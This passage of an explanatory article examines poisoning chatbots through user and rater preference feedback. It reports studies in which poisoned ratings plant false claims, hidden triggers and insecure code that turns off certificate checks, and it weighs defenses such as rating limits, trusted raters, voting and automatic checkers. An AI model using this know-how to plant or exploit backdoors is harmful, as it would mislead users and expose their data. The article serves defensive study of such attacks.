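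The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions, the kind users normally ask. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 ratings were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it repeated the planted claims in 16 percent of answers, but a real company is unlikely to receive half its ratings from one attacker.

The researchers also used different training settings for the two kinds of test. For open answers, the learning rate was one fifth as high and they went through the data three times instead of once, so some of the difference between the columns may come from the training rather than the type of question.

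Insecure code was much easier to plant. The planted flaw turned off the check that a program is connected to the genuine website, which could let an intruder read or change the data. Hillel and colleagues do not say how often the model made this mistake in open answers before the attack, so the size of the increase is unclear. They suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to train it to state a new claim that contradicts what it learned earlier.

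The RLHF formula shows why. Suppose a chatbot already writes the insecure version in 10 percent of its programs, and poisoned ratings give that version 1.5 points more reward. With β at 0.5, its share rises to 69 percent. If the chatbot calls an invented animal real in only one of a million answers, even a 5-point advantage at the same β raises the rate to only about 2 percent.

Someone with enough access can still use preference training to teach a model a false claim. When the researchers wrote the training answers themselves, as a person who edits a dataset could, the model chose the false claim in 97 percent of multiple-choice tests and repeated it in 93 percent of open answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

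Hillel and colleagues also repeated the user's attack with DPO and found much smaller effects than with KTO. They report 11 percent for multiple-choice tests and 5 percent for open answers with DPO, compared with 51 to 65 percent for multiple-choice tests with KTO. They call the effects of the two methods comparable, but these figures don't support that. The choice of training method seems to matter a great deal.

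### From a simulation to a real chatbot

The experiment used a model far smaller than the best chatbots of 2026, and a script assigned all the ratings. The experiment can't show how a company would select, filter or weight real users' clicks. A company might use a thumbs-down only to find conversations for its staff to review, in which case the attacker's rating would never act as a reward.

A real attacker's ratings would also make up a much smaller share of the data. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in 1,000 of them had rated a single answer each week, OpenAI would have received about 500,000 ratings a week, and 200 poisoned ratings would have made up 0.04 percent of them instead of 10 percent.

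It's unclear how much protection this would give. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 percent of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mathematical result that an attacker needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows, because that result concerns steering the model toward a complete target. Most ordinary ratings have nothing to do with one invented news story, so they don't counteract it. Nobody in these studies tested whether the pattern continues with millions of ratings.

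None of these studies confirms a case of someone deliberately poisoning a released chatbot through its ratings. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because companies rarely publish their ratings and a small bias would be difficult to trace. The GPT-4o rollback suggests that users' clicks can help make a major chatbot worse, but there is no sign that those users meant to cause harm.

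### Limiting how much one person can do

A company could limit how many ratings it uses from each account. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply 200 ratings. This is easy to do, but it discards useful feedback from people who rate many answers honestly, and an attacker can open more accounts. A limit on the number of ratings about one subject might work better if the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, but it would slow the correction of a real mistake that many users had reported.

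Paid raters are easier to limit because the developer knows who they are. To keep each rater's share of the data below 0.5 percent, the developer would need more than 200 raters with equal workloads. Recruiting and training that many people costs more than doing so for 40, and several dishonest raters could still work together.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another rate the answers. Someone who planted a trigger in a prompt would then have no control over how the answers were rated. The developer would have to pay a second person to read each prompt, and the defense fails if the two people cooperate.

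A company could protect user feedback the same way, by taking prompts from users but having its own raters judge the answers. The company would then lose the main advantage of a thumbs-up, which is free and comes from the person who needed the answer. A cheaper option is to ignore ratings when the answer mostly repeats text from the user's prompt. But this would also remove ratings on legitimate work such as proofreading, and an attacker might find a less obvious way to steer the answer.

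### Trusted raters and second opinions

Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend training the reward model on data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the example answers. They tested this by having a clean reward model choose among a poisoned chatbot's answers. It rarely picked answers with planted mentions until most of the answers contained them, which left few clean ones to choose from. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on these choices, so the test shows only which answers the clean reward model picked.

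Data from trusted raters costs more, and a small group of them will cover fewer subjects and languages than a large group of users. Trustworthy raters can also make mistakes, and a developer may trust the wrong person.

Second opinions can expose a dishonest rater, but a few spot checks may not be enough. Suppose two honest raters agree 73 percent of the time, as InstructGPT's did. If a second rater checks 5 percent of one rater's 1,060 comparisons, they would disagree about 14 times if the first rater was honest. They would disagree about 19 times if the first rater had reversed a fifth of their choices, a difference that could easily be chance. If the developer checked 20 percent, the numbers would be about 58 and 77, which is unlikely to be chance.

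Checking that many comparisons would add roughly $100,000 to a $500,000 ratings contract. The checks would work better than estimated if the dishonest rater reversed obvious choices, for example by preferring instructions for violence to a refusal, because honest raters agree more often on those, and worse if the rater reversed only close calls.

### Voting, robust training and strategyproof rules

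A developer can also have several people judge every comparison and use the majority choice. If 5 percent of raters are dishonest and three people chosen at random judge each comparison, dishonest raters will form a majority in only about 0.7 percent of comparisons. But using three raters triples the cost of rating, and a single dishonest rater still casts the deciding vote when the two honest ones disagree. A majority can also overrule the only rater who knows the subject.

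Voting is hard to apply to feedback buttons. Each user normally sees a different answer in a private conversation, so each answer gets only one vote. The company could show the same answer to other people, but it would have to avoid exposing private messages.

Changing the training method is cheaper than paying for more ratings, but the evidence is discouraging. Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels. The attack lowered the targeted qualities by an average of 28.6 points with rDPO, compared with 30.0 with ordinary DPO. A method designed for random mistakes may offer little protection against wrong labels that are all biased in the same direction.

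IPO, another alternative to DPO, reduced the average damage to 22.7 points. The researchers think it helped because it limits overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely. But without the trigger, the poisoned IPO model differed more from its clean version than the poisoned DPO model did from its own. That could make an attack easier to notice, but it also makes ordinary users more likely to be affected.

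*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) focuses on raters' incentives. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker standard allows a small gain from lying, up to a limit the developer can state.

Suppose three raters vote on how cautious a chatbot should be, and they want levels of 4, 5 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. If the developer uses the average, the third rater can raise it from 5.3 to 6.3 by claiming to want 10. The median, or middle value, would stay at 5 despite the exaggeration. But it would also ignore how strongly the third rater feels, even if that person has noticed a serious danger.

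Strategyproof rules don't identify false statements. If most raters believe that vinegar works as well as bleach, the rule isn't designed to correct them. The paper also assumes that the raters represent the people whose preferences the chatbot should follow, and an organized group of attackers would violate this assumption. Its analysis covers people who consistently pretend to have different preferences, but not people who reverse individual choices after seeing the answers, which is close to what the simulated dishonest raters did.

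### Checks that need no ratings

Automatic checkers replace the rater, so a dishonest thumbs-up can't change the reward. A program could easily catch the insecure code from the user attack, and Hillel and colleagues used such a check to count how often the flaw appeared.

Someone still has to write a check for each kind of flaw, and a check for one setting won't detect a different security hole. An attacker who learns which flaws the developer checks for can choose a different one.

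A developer could check factual answers against web pages, but an attacker could then publish false pages instead of giving false ratings. If the attacker invented an animal, a search for it might find only the attacker's website.
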